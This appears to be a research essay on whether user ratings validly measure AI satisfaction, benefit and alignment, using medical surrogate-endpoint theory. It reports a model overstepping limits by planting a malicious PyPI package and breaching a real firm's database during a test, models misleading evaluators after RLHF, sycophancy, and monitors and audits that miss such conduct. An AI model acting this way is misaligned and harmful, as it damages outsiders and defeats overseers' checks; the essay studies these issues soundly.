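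For some uses of AI, such as writing a bedtime story, the user's enjoyment is most of the point. But if the user wants help with a tax return, whether a deduction is valid doesn't depend on what they think of it. Search researchers define satisfaction as the *perceived* fulfilment of a need for information, so a wrong answer that looks right can still satisfy the user.

A report can also be accurate and still leave out something decisive. Flosequinan was a heart failure drug that widened blood vessels and made the heart beat harder and faster. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Flosequinan* (2010), the FACET trial found that adding 100 mg a day to standard treatment improved patients' exercise capacity and quality of life. People who get breathless on the stairs value being able to do more, whatever else a drug does.

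A larger trial, PROFILE, then measured survival in 2,354 people with severe heart failure who were randomly assigned to flosequinan or a placebo (Packer, Pitt and colleagues, 2017, *Long-Term Effects of Flosequinan on the Morbidity and Mortality of Patients*). In the first month, patients on flosequinan were more likely to say they felt better. After the trial ended, those coming off flosequinan were more likely than those coming off placebo to report symptoms or need treatment for worsening heart failure, which suggests the drug had been helping. But over an average of ten months, 255 patients died on flosequinan and 192 on placebo. If the groups were about equal in size, that is one extra death for every 19 patients treated.

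These patients were right about how they felt, but they could not feel that their risk of death had risen from about 16 to 22 percent.

The FDA's draft guidance *Treatment for Heart Failure* (2019) accepts that a drug can be approved for improving symptoms or physical function without lengthening life, but it also advises companies on the need to assess effects on mortality. The same position makes sense for AI. Evidence that users like a model update is worthwhile, but the developer must still check for harms that users can't perceive.

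### The case for deferring to users

A defender of ratings can reply that somebody has to weigh the benefits against the harms, and that the user has the best claim to do it because outsiders often guess wrong about what people want. *Heart failure awareness in the Korean general population* reports a survey of the public in which 71.0 percent said they would prefer a heart failure treatment that improved quality of life, and only 17.6 percent preferred one that extended life. The question was hypothetical for most of them, but a doctor who assumed that everyone puts survival first would have been wrong about the majority.

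For a time, the FDA was prepared to let patients make this choice about flosequinan. In June 1993 the Pink Sheet, a trade publication, reported an official's description of the drug's new warning, which would restrict it to patients "willing to accept the risk of death". (The manufacturer withdrew the drug later that year.)

Overruling users can also be a harm in itself. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's in Charge?* that values are personal, and that an AI risks disempowering users when it substitutes its own value judgments for theirs. The argument also applies to developers, who have interests of their own. If they can dismiss ratings whenever they think users are mistaken, users lose one of their few ways of correcting developers.

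This is a strong argument about values but a much weaker one about facts. With the flosequinan warning, patients would have been deciding whether to accept a risk that a trial had measured. Patients who took the drug before the trial's results came out had not accepted that risk, because nobody knew about it. Some would have stopped if they had seen the figures, and others would have decided that easier breathing was worth the risk, but we can't tell which patients would have stopped from their earlier approval of the drug.

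Sharma and colleagues found something similar in conversations with the chatbot Claude. In one group of about 50 cases, users sent romantic partners or relatives messages that the AI had drafted or coached, and many immediately regretted it ("it wasn't me"). In another group of about 50, users came to believe conspiracy theories and other distortions that the AI had endorsed, and some ended relationships or lost money. Most of these users still believed what they had been told, and in separate feedback data, conversations of this kind drew a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Such cases were very rare. Asking for a second rating wouldn't catch them while the user is still deceived, because the false belief that led to the harm also leads the user to approve.

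A better standard is what users would approve of if they knew the relevant facts. This still lets users decide what they value. If someone knows their novel is mediocre and enjoys hearing an AI praise it anyway, others should mostly respect that choice. The same reasoning doesn't cover someone who quits a job because the AI called their novel brilliant, since they didn't know it was mediocre. Nobody can observe a fully informed judgment, so researchers have to estimate it, and that means relying on the outside expert whom the defender of ratings wanted to keep out.

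### Why alignment is the hardest candidate

A user who got bad tax advice may eventually find out. Alignment is harder to judge because it concerns what a system would do across all the situations it might encounter, including those where the harm falls on someone else. A rating covers one interaction, from the point of view of the person who made the request.

In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic had explained in July that each model's task was to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Each model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

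To reach its target, one model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, expecting the target to install it. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and one leaked login details that the model used to enter a real security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

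The model was pursuing its assigned task throughout. A customer who had set that task might have given a thumbs-down because the session timed out before the model finished. If the model had succeeded, the customer would probably have given a thumbs-up. Neither rating would have reflected the break-in unless the customer had read through nearly 1,900 logged actions. The companies that the model affected had no way to rate it. Anthropic found the first three incidents only by searching about 141,000 test runs, and that search missed the fourth.

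The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The incident is therefore evidence that a thumbs-up can hide something like this, but not of how often it does.

Anthropic then restarted the model from points partway through the transcript and changed small details. With no reminder about which systems were in scope, the model never stopped. It stopped 90 percent of the time when a reminder came last, but only 40 percent when the same reminder came three steps earlier. Two users could therefore have given almost identical instructions and seen opposite behaviour. Each could have accurately rated what they saw without learning how the model tends to behave.

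Alignment also has no countable event like death. Doctors agree on when a patient has died, and each patient dies only once. The four incidents comprised seven test runs because one model attacked the same company in four of them, which could count as one failure or four. Judgments about a single event can also change. In July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. By September, after further analysis of the same transcripts, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and their conduct reckless.

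The rarity of these incidents is another obstacle. The first three account for six of the 141,000 runs, or about one in 23,500. To have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate between two models, a developer would need to run each model roughly 740,000 times and check every run for misconduct.

### What researchers could measure instead

Researchers can test user ratings against an imperfect measure of the true endpoint, as long as that measure is closer to the endpoint than the ratings are and doesn't miss the same things.

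| True endpoint | Possible reference measure | Why it is still a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Put a direct question to a random sample of users | Politeness, mood and the wording of the question affect the answer |
| Benefit | Follow up weeks or months later, and record events such as a rejected tax return | Some users don't reply, and some never discover that they were misled |
| Benefit | Ask independent experts to judge the answer without seeing the rating | Experts judge the advice, not what it did to the user, and may not share the user's values |
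| Alignment | Run behavioural audits, which place the model in test situations where it could misbehave | The model may behave differently in situations that the designers didn't think of, or that it doesn't take for a test |
| Alignment | Search records of real use for harmful actions | The search can miss harm, and the records may not show what happened to outsiders |

Satisfaction is the easiest of these to measure, but Fleming warned that patients' reports are hard to validate, often have missing data and require blinding, which means that patients don't know which treatment they received. An A/B test can provide the blinding if users don't notice which version they have. Missing data is the bigger problem. Few users rate anything, so researchers should ask a random sample. Watching what users do can't replace asking them. Wang and colleagues point out that someone who spends a long time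 on a web page after reading an AI summary may have found the summary inadequate, or so interesting that they wanted to know more.

Measuring benefit mainly requires following the same people over time. Sharma and colleagues could examine only one conversation at a time, so they mostly measured the potential for harm, and could identify actual harm only when users mentioned it in that conversation. Follow-up is most useful after an A/B test, because randomization can separate the chatbot's effect from everything else that changes people's finances or relationships. Expert judgment is quicker and can catch errors that users never discover. It works best for questions with a right answer, as in tax law, and less well for advice on whether to leave a partner.

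The reference measures for alignment are the weakest. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 standardized safety tests for AI and found that 81 percent covered only risks their designers had defined in advance. Many tests record a stand-in for harm, such as how often a model refuses a dangerous request. Yu and colleagues object that halving a score for toxic language need not halve the harm people suffer. Only 36 of the tests distinguished harms by severity, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for where the lines were drawn.

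More elaborate audits have similar problems. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and says that building tests representative of how a system behaves in use is an open research problem. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident that Anthropic built later, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 percent. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that they were in a simulation, and this time they were right. The result may mean that they would attack a real company, or only that they can recognize a simulation.

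Searching records of real use avoids that ambiguity, but depends on recognizing harm in them. Anthropic tested a monitor that examines a model's written reasoning after the fact, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. A user who trusts a system's account of its own work can make the same mistake, so agreement between such a monitor and user ratings would be poor evidence that the ratings were valid. A better check would examine what the system did to files, accounts and other people's machines, without relying on its explanation.

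## Studies that measured AI users' approval and their outcomes together

A few studies have recorded both what people thought of an AI and how those people fared. In the strongest, researchers randomly assigned people to different chatbots, or to work with or without AI. None of them measured alignment, so they mainly show how well approval tracks benefit. Data from real conversations with Claude and OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o are weaker evidence about causes, but they involve the thumbs-up ratings that developers use.

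### Experiments with flattering chatbots

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiments on its effects. The first version had two experiments with 1,604 people, and the version in *Science* (2026) adds a third, for a total of 2,405 people.

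In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where posters ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong each time. Participants read an AI reply that sided with either the poster or the forum. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. One version of the model was instructed to treat the user's actions as justified, and the other to treat them as unjustified. In both experiments, the researchers randomly assigned people to a reply or version.

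| Effect of the flattering AI, compared with the critical one | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | Up 62% | Up 25% |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | Down 28% | Down 10% |
| Rating of the response's quality | Up 9% | Up 9% |
| Willingness to use the AI again | Up 13% | Up 13% |

The people who imagined a dispute also wrote a message to the other person involved. About 75 percent apologized or admitted fault after a critical reply from the AI, compared with 50 percent after a flattering one.

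These results resemble the surrogate paradox, although demonstrating it fully would also require evidence that higher-rated answers usually serve people better. Participants evidently didn't notice the flattery, since they praised the AI as objective or fair about as often whichever version they had used, according to Cheng and colleagues.

In the experiment that appears only in the *Science* version, researchers told some of the 801 participants that a human had written the reply. This raised those participants' ratings of its quality and their trust in its source, but flattery distorted their judgment as much as it did the other participants'. Ratings can therefore change even when the response and its effect on the user stay the same.

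It is less clear how much harm the flattery did. The forum had given a verdict on the imagined disputes, so people who became surer of themselves were probably moving away from the truth, at least as the forum saw it. Nobody had judged the real conflicts. Some of those participants may have been in the right, but the critical AI was instructed to treat their conduct as unacceptable anyway. The live experiment shows that the AI's stance changes people's minds and that they prefer agreement, but not that agreement made their judgment less accurate. It also measured people's intentions, not whether they made up with anyone.

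The measured effect also depends on what the flattering AI is compared with. Cheng and colleagues compared it with a critical AI and left out a neutral one because they found that people often took neutral replies as mild approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral AI. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering AI did not make people blame the other party more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral AI did. Part of the gap that Cheng and colleagues measured may therefore come from the critical AI making people more contrite. Developers seldom choose between a flattering model and a critical one, so the effect of a typical model update is probably smaller than that gap.

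Ibrahim and colleagues also ran the longest experiment on flattery. Over three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or used no AI. Compared with people who used the neutral AI, those who used the flattering one rated their conversations as more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice. But they were less satisfied with their social lives away from the chatbot (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

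The difference is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had preregistered the measure as exploratory. People in the flattering group spent as much time with others, and felt about as well understood by them, as people in the neutral group did. But they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and this accounted for part of the drop in satisfaction. If that explanation is right, users would have little reason to connect the drop with the chatbot and would keep rating it highly.

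A developer can't tell from a thumbs-up which qualities of an AI the user is rewarding, but more specific questions can help show this. In a separate experiment with 391 people, the flattering AI scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support, for making people feel valued and for giving them certainty. It did not score significantly higher for practical advice or new perspectives. Another 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels, and 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best, whereas those who preferred the challenging AI tended to say that it gave the most objective advice.

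### Personal advice and well-being

People can approve of advice that does them no measurable good. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, tested this in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* with a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. A control group talked to it about hobbies.

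Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the AI's advice. Following advice is arguably stronger evidence than a rating that someone thought the advice was good. Yet their well-being dipped temporarily after the conversation, and by the follow-up it was no different from that of people who had chatted about hobbies. Only 0.09 percent of the AI's messages contained potentially harmful advice, and the researchers' filter stopped those before anyone saw them.

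A developer who took the trial's high rate of advice-following as evidence of improved well-being would have been wrong. But the trial doesn't show that the advice was useless. Both groups talked to a chatbot, so both may have benefited, and a single conversation may be too little to change how someone feels weeks later.

In the same trial, approval and benefit did rise together with one change to the AI. Some participants talked to a version that had their personal details, including their answers to questions about the problem. They followed its advice slightly more often than participants whose version lacked these details (77.7 percent compared with 73.6 percent) and reported higher well-being at the follow-up.

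*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long trial that varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with the user. This had no detectable effect on emotional health (the estimate was zero, with a plausible range of 0.05 standard deviations either way). The estimated effect on social health was an improvement of 0.04 standard deviations, which chance could easily explain. These estimates are precise enough to rule out a large average harm over a month, but not serious harm to a few people.

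The trial also varied whether the AI could draw on earlier conversations. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that this changed neither how appealing people found the AI nor their social and emotional health. Approval and outcome matched here too, but two null results provide little evidence about whether ratings would track a real effect.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a five-day trial in which 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot. Some used a version that had information about them from a survey or earlier sessions, and others used a version that had none. People's ratings of the AI's usefulness and competence, and how close they felt to it, depended more on how long they had been using it than on which version they used. But people using different versions still differed in how much they disclosed and how receptive they were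 to advice. A developer who looked only at perceived usefulness could easily have missed those differences. Without a control group, a developer comparing ratings from the first and fifth days could also have mistaken the effect of familiarity for an improvement in the model.

### Perceived and actual gains in work and study

In work and study, the outcome is easier to measure. Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR), an independent AI evaluator, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that the programmers estimated afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20 percent, but it had increased their time by 19 percent.

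The slowdown is uncertain because so few people took part. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which re-analyses METR's data, also estimates it at 19 percent, but with a plausible range from roughly zero to 42 percent. The 20 percent saving the programmers believed they had made is still far outside that range.

The tools have since improved. *Counting the Bandages* reports that returning programmers took about 18 percent less time with AI in METR's follow-up in late 2025. Programmers in the original trial had wrongly believed that AI was saving them a similar amount of time. Only nine programmers returned, and METR warned that selection may have distorted the result, so this is weak evidence about the tools. But it illustrates how a favourable opinion can be wrong about one version of a product and roughly right about a later one.

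Even before METR's first trial, developers in some workplaces would have had good reason to be enthusiastic about AI. *How much does AI impact development speed* (2024), a randomized trial inside a company, found that developers with AI worked about 21 percent faster, after allowing for other factors. METR's programmers knew their projects unusually well, which may have left AI less to add. Developers can feel that AI saved them time in either setting, so they can't tell from that feeling which setting they are in.

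Students who use AI can misjudge how much they have learned. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version designed to give hints instead of answers, and some without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised students' practice grades by 48 percent. In a later exam without AI, those students scored 17 percent lower than students who had practised without AI, but they didn't think they had learned less. Students who had used the hint-giving version did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI, but thought they had done better.

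In another trial, Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, taught 194 Harvard physics students one topic in class and another with a specially designed AI tutor, in random order. Students learned more with the tutor in less time, and also felt more engaged and motivated. Positive feedback from students can therefore accompany either better or worse learning, depending on how the tutor works.

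### Thumbs-up ratings in real conversations

The randomized studies relied mostly on survey questions. Sharma and colleagues instead analysed thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in their study of Claude, which they presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They were looking for disempowerment, by which they mean that a conversation leaves someone holding less accurate beliefs, making value judgments that are not really their own, or acting against their values.

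Sharma and colleagues mostly assessed a conversation's potential to disempower the user, rather than actual harm. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, about one in 1,300 had severe potential for creating false beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a user's delusion. To study ratings, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. An AI model classified these conversations, and the researchers compared the share of thumbs-ups in each category with the average.

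| Kind of disempowerment | Share of thumbs-ups where there was moderate or severe potential | Share of thumbs-ups where there were signs it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments that are not the user's own | Above average | Below average |
| Actions against the user's values | Above average | Below average |

The simplest explanation is that users like these conversations until they realize something has gone wrong, and that users who adopted false beliefs did not realize it.

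This reading is plausible, but the contrast comes partly from the method. The main sign that someone had acted against their values was regret expressed in the conversation, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to give a thumbs-up. Signs that someone had adopted a false belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from satisfied users. The data confirm that ratings reflect users' own view of what happened, but they cannot show how often people acted on bad advice and regretted it later without telling Claude.

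The higher ratings for conversations with disempowering potential don't have this problem, but they have others. Sharma and colleagues point out that each rating applied to a whole conversation, and that they don't know how the same user would have rated a less disempowering answer. People who seek validation may give higher ratings in general. The pattern held within each subject area, so differences in topic don't explain it, but the comparison is still between different users and doesn't show that disempowering answers caused the higher ratings. Anthropic adds that people tend to rate conversations that were notably good or bad, so the sample probably over-represents both.

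Sharma and colleagues then asked whether training would reward the same behaviour. They generated 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies, such as telling a user what to do in a moral dilemma instead of helping them decide. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each. The researchers then used a preference model, a kind of reward model that estimates which of several answers people would prefer, to choose the best reply from progressively larger sets. If the preference model favoured disempowering replies, their share of its choices should have risen as the sets grew.

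The share of disempowering replies barely changed. This is a better result than the thumbs-up data suggested, possibly because Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour answers that are helpful, honest and harmless, not merely popular. But the preference model also did not reliably steer Claude away from disempowering replies. The test was artificial, and Sharma and colleagues found that the AI grader sometimes classified near-identical replies differently, which could hide a modest effect. Users can therefore rate a harmful kind of reply highly without training amplifying it, if developers combine ratings with other signals.

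### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o shows what can happen when reward signals other than user ratings are too weak. The update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, and one of its changes added a reward signal based on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. OpenAI later concluded that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

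The candidate did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in the A/B test liked it. Some of the company's expert testers, who try out each model by hand, thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, so the company had no measurement of it to weigh against the favourable results. It launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and has since called this the wrong decision.

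*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes that decision in more detail, based on *New York Times* interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had A/B tested several candidates. Users preferred the responses of one, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the rate of return had become an important measure of success at the company. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Staff set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem, but OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B results.

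The A/B test was also less independent than it looked, because it counted thumbs-ups, which OpenAI had used in training. A model trained on thumbs-ups would likely receive more of them whether or not it had become more useful.

OpenAI completed the launch on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained about absurd flattery. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal" café, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Employees who investigated concluded that the training had given too much weight to conversations that users liked.

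Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic, and these included the March version that OpenAI had just restored. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to return to an even earlier version because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The fuller account, published days later, promised changes to the release process:

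- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a launch even when A/B results were good.
- Sycophancy tests would become part of the release process.
- The judgment of expert testers would carry more weight.
- Some volunteers might try new models before the general release.

The most important of these changes is the power to block a launch, because OpenAI heard its testers' doubts in April and overrode them. Later events suggest that the commercial pressure remained. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It was less validating, and outside experts judged it safer, but some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

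We can't tell from this episode how much harm the update did, because OpenAI's A/B test measured approval and use but not what happened to users, and the public launch had no comparison group. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Those cases are not limited to the few days when HH was the public version, and nobody knows how many would have occurred anyway. But the episode does show that a model can win an A/B test on ratings and return visits because of behaviour that its developer considers unacceptable.

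Return visits may be no better a guide to how users are doing than thumbs-ups. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may use it more, so heavy use may not have caused their problems. Even so, a company that counts every additional visit as a success will count visits from people who are doing badly.

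### Harms that users notice and harms that they miss

Together, these studies suggest that users give lower ratings for a harm if they notice it before rating and attribute it to the AI. The Claude users who regretted sending a message knew Claude had drafted it, saw the result and came back to complain, and their ratings were low. Users who had adopted a false belief noticed nothing wrong. Participants in the three-week experiment rated each conversation soon after it ended and had no obvious reason to blame a chatbot they found helpful for a slightly less satisfying social life.

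Noticing a harm often requires a comparison that the user can't make. METR's programmers experienced the slowdown themselves, but none of them did the same task both with and without AI. Doctors who prescribed flecainide similarly couldn't see how the same patient would have done without it.

This may also explain why users reacted so differently to OpenAI's A/B test and the public launch. A user who hears that their idea is brilliant may take it as a deserved compliment. When thousands of people post similar compliments, including one for a deliberately bad business idea, the flattery becomes obvious. Or most users may still have liked the model, while a vocal minority didn't. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the complaints as coming from the most vocal users, and nobody has published ratings that would settle the question.

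This pattern is inferred from a small number of studies that measured very different outcomes, and no experiment has tested it directly. A test could randomly assign people to an AI that makes obvious mistakes, one that makes hidden mistakes, or one that makes neither, and then compare their ratings. If the pattern is right, ratings should be fairly reliable when users can check the result themselves, as with a recipe or a program that either runs or doesn't. They should be least reliable for advice whose effects appear late or whose errors are persuasive.

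Even a harm that users notice can have little effect on average ratings. Suppose an update doubled the rate of conversations with severe potential for false beliefs, from one in 1,300 to two in 1,300. Suppose also that every additional affected user recognized the problem and gave a thumbs-down instead of a thumbs-up. If these users rated as often as everyone else, the share of thumbs-ups would fall by less than 0.08 percentage points. If the update also made ordinary conversations slightly more pleasant, the share would rise.

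## User ratings judged by the validation tests

User ratings do well on medicine's validation tests when the true endpoint is user satisfaction, and less well when it is benefit to the user. When the endpoint is alignment, nobody has the data needed for the most important test.

| Test | Satisfaction | Benefit | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual-level association | Strong, because a rating is a report of satisfaction | Present but partial, and weak where users can't check the answer | Unmeasured, and limited to conduct that users see |
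| Prentice criterion | Close to met | Fails | Fails |
| Trial-level association | Likely, but untested against a survey of random users | Unknown, and the nearest evidence conflicts | Unknown, with no data |

### Individual-level association

The individual-level test checks whether higher-rated answers tend to be better. If "better" means more satisfying to the user, this is almost automatic, although the few users who rate answers may not be typical.

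The most detailed evidence on benefit comes from doctors. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 choices that clinicians made between pairs of AI answers to medical questions, without knowing which model wrote which. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 for accuracy and harmlessness, with negative scores for content that could mislead or do harm.

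In the 5,168 comparisons with complete data, clinicians chose the answer they had scored lower on accuracy only 2.1 percent of the time, and the answer they had scored lower on harmlessness only 4.0 percent of the time. But the chosen answer scored no higher on accuracy in 39 percent of comparisons and no higher on harmlessness in 46 percent, mostly because the two answers tied, so something else must have decided those votes. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did.

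A vote is therefore some evidence of safety, but the figures probably overstate its strength because the same clinician supplied both the vote and the scores. A clinician who missed a mistake would have been too favorable in both.

Ratings look worse when researchers compare them with a known right answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program, and paid them more for correct judgments. People still misjudged 41 to 43 percent of the answers and 31 percent of the programs. They would have misjudged about half by guessing.

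No study has measured how closely ratings correlate with alignment across conversations. Someone who gives an AI agent a task can rate only the conduct they see. Even within a conversation, ratings may be higher when alignment is worse, since Claude's users gave more thumbs-ups than average in conversations that showed signs they had adopted false beliefs.

### The Prentice criterion

Ratings meet the Prentice criterion only if, once we know an answer's rating, it makes no difference to the expected outcome which version of the model produced it. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, point out that a treatment violates the criterion if it affects the outcome directly, or through something that nobody has measured. A model update can do so in at least five ways:

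- It can make wrong answers more convincing, so that users approve of more of them.
- It can harm people outside the conversation, who have no way to rate it.
- It can have effects that appear after the user has rated, such as a tax penalty or a poor exam result.
- It can change what an agent does out of the user's sight, for example to files or other people's accounts.
- It can change how much people rely on the AI. If each conversation does a little harm and people have twice as many conversations, the harm doubles while the average rating stays the same.

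Wen and colleagues demonstrated the first of these. They trained small models with reinforcement learning, using rewards that approximated human approval, and compared people's judgments before and after the training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers that people approved | Judgments that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, people's judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
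| Passage questions, votes from a public website | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. If the Prentice criterion had held, an approved answer would have been as likely to be correct after training as before. If 40 percent of the programs had been correct both times, and people had approved 70 percent of the correct ones, the measured approval rates for wrong programs would mean that an approved program was correct 61 percent of the time before training and 49 percent afterwards.

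The trained models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Their wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test people wrote for them. People spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people far less. The models are dated, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones, but the experiment shows that ordinary training can weaken the link between approval and correctness.

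Margueritte and colleagues note that the criterion is more plausible for a set of measures than for a single one. A developer could combine ratings with complaints, corrections and repeated requests. But these all come from the user, and none would reflect damage to a stranger's computer. In *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026), Dean, Neufeld and colleagues describe a similar limit on AI models that predict heart failure from electrical recordings of the heart. A prediction, however accurate, can replace the true outcome only if the treatment's mechanism shows up in the recording, and researchers can't test that without data on the true outcome.

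Fewer such routes exist for satisfaction. One is that an update may change why people rate. Users of Meta's chatbot often left a heart to say goodbye, so a version that prompted more goodbyes could get more hearts from equally satisfied users.

### Four levels of validity

A surrogate that fails the Prentice criterion may still be useful for comparing updates. Schultzberg proves this in the October 2026 paper on when a company can release a change without an A/B test. The surrogate there is the score from a company's pre-release tests, known as an offline evaluation or eval, and the true endpoint is a user outcome. People can mean four different things when they call an eval valid:

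| Level | What one compares | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output-level | Individual outputs | An automated judge agrees with human judges |
| Cross-system | Different models | Models with high benchmark scores are also the ones people prefer |
| Unit-level | Users within one trial | The Prentice criterion holds |
| Trial-level | Changes to a product | Changes that raised the eval score also improved the outcome |

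Companies usually collect output-level or cross-system evidence. The decision to release a particular change depends on trial-level evidence.

Schultzberg proves that unit-level and trial-level validity are independent by constructing an example of each without the other. In the first example, every update affects users only through the eval score, so the Prentice criterion holds. Each update raises the score by 1 or 2 points. But a higher score helps users under some updates and hurts them under others, so the total effect on the outcome is equally likely to be +1 or −1, regardless of how much the score rose.

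In the second example, each update affects the score and the outcome through separate mechanisms but raises both by the same amount, so trial-level validity is perfect. The Prentice criterion still fails because, among users with the same score, those who received the update have better outcomes.

Ratings could resemble the second example. An update may affect people in ways that ratings miss, but ratings would still be a good guide if those effects were closely correlated with changes in ratings across updates. Only data from many updates can show whether that correlation exists.

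### Correcting for noise in past tests

To validate an eval at the trial level, a company needs a record of past changes and the measured effect of each on the eval and the outcome. Chance errors in both measurements hide part of the relationship between the two effects.

Schultzberg's running example is a customer support agent with 200 past changes. Their true effects on the eval have a variance of 4, and chance error adds 1, so 80 percent of the observed variance is real. Their true effects on the outcome have a variance of 0.09, and chance error adds another 0.09, so only half is real. A true trial-level R-squared of 0.6 then appears as

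0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

A team that took the 0.24 at face value might discard a useful measure. Schultzberg's correction subtracts the known chance variance from each observed variance before calculating R-squared. In simulations with 200 changes, this removed most of the bias.

The correction assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. When Schultzberg simulated errors with a correlation of 0.5, a true R-squared of 0.6 was estimated as 0.98. This bias is a serious risk when validating user ratings, because the easiest method is to take ratings and outcomes from the same conversations. If one version received easier requests by chance, its ratings and outcomes would both look better. A developer can reduce the risk by splitting users at random and taking ratings from one half and outcomes from the other.

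Technology companies learned from collections of past A/B tests before applying the idea to language models. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, used 307 tests of a recommendation system to choose short-term measures that predict a long-term one. They show that the best choice depends on the size of the new experiment. A small experiment needs a measure with little chance error, but a large one can use a noisier measure that agrees better with the long-term outcome. If a developer can test an update on millions of users, the number of ratings is therefore a weak reason to prefer them to a measure that tracks benefit more closely.

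### The rule for shipping, testing or killing a change

Schultzberg uses the corrected relationship to decide how to handle each new change. A team releases the change if its eval result indicates that harm is sufficiently unlikely, drops it if the result indicates that a benefit is sufficiently unlikely, and otherwise runs an A/B test. In the running example, the team accepts a 10 percent chance of error. It releases a change that raises the eval score by at least 2.94 points, drops one that lowers it by at least 3.02 points, and runs an A/B test on anything in between.

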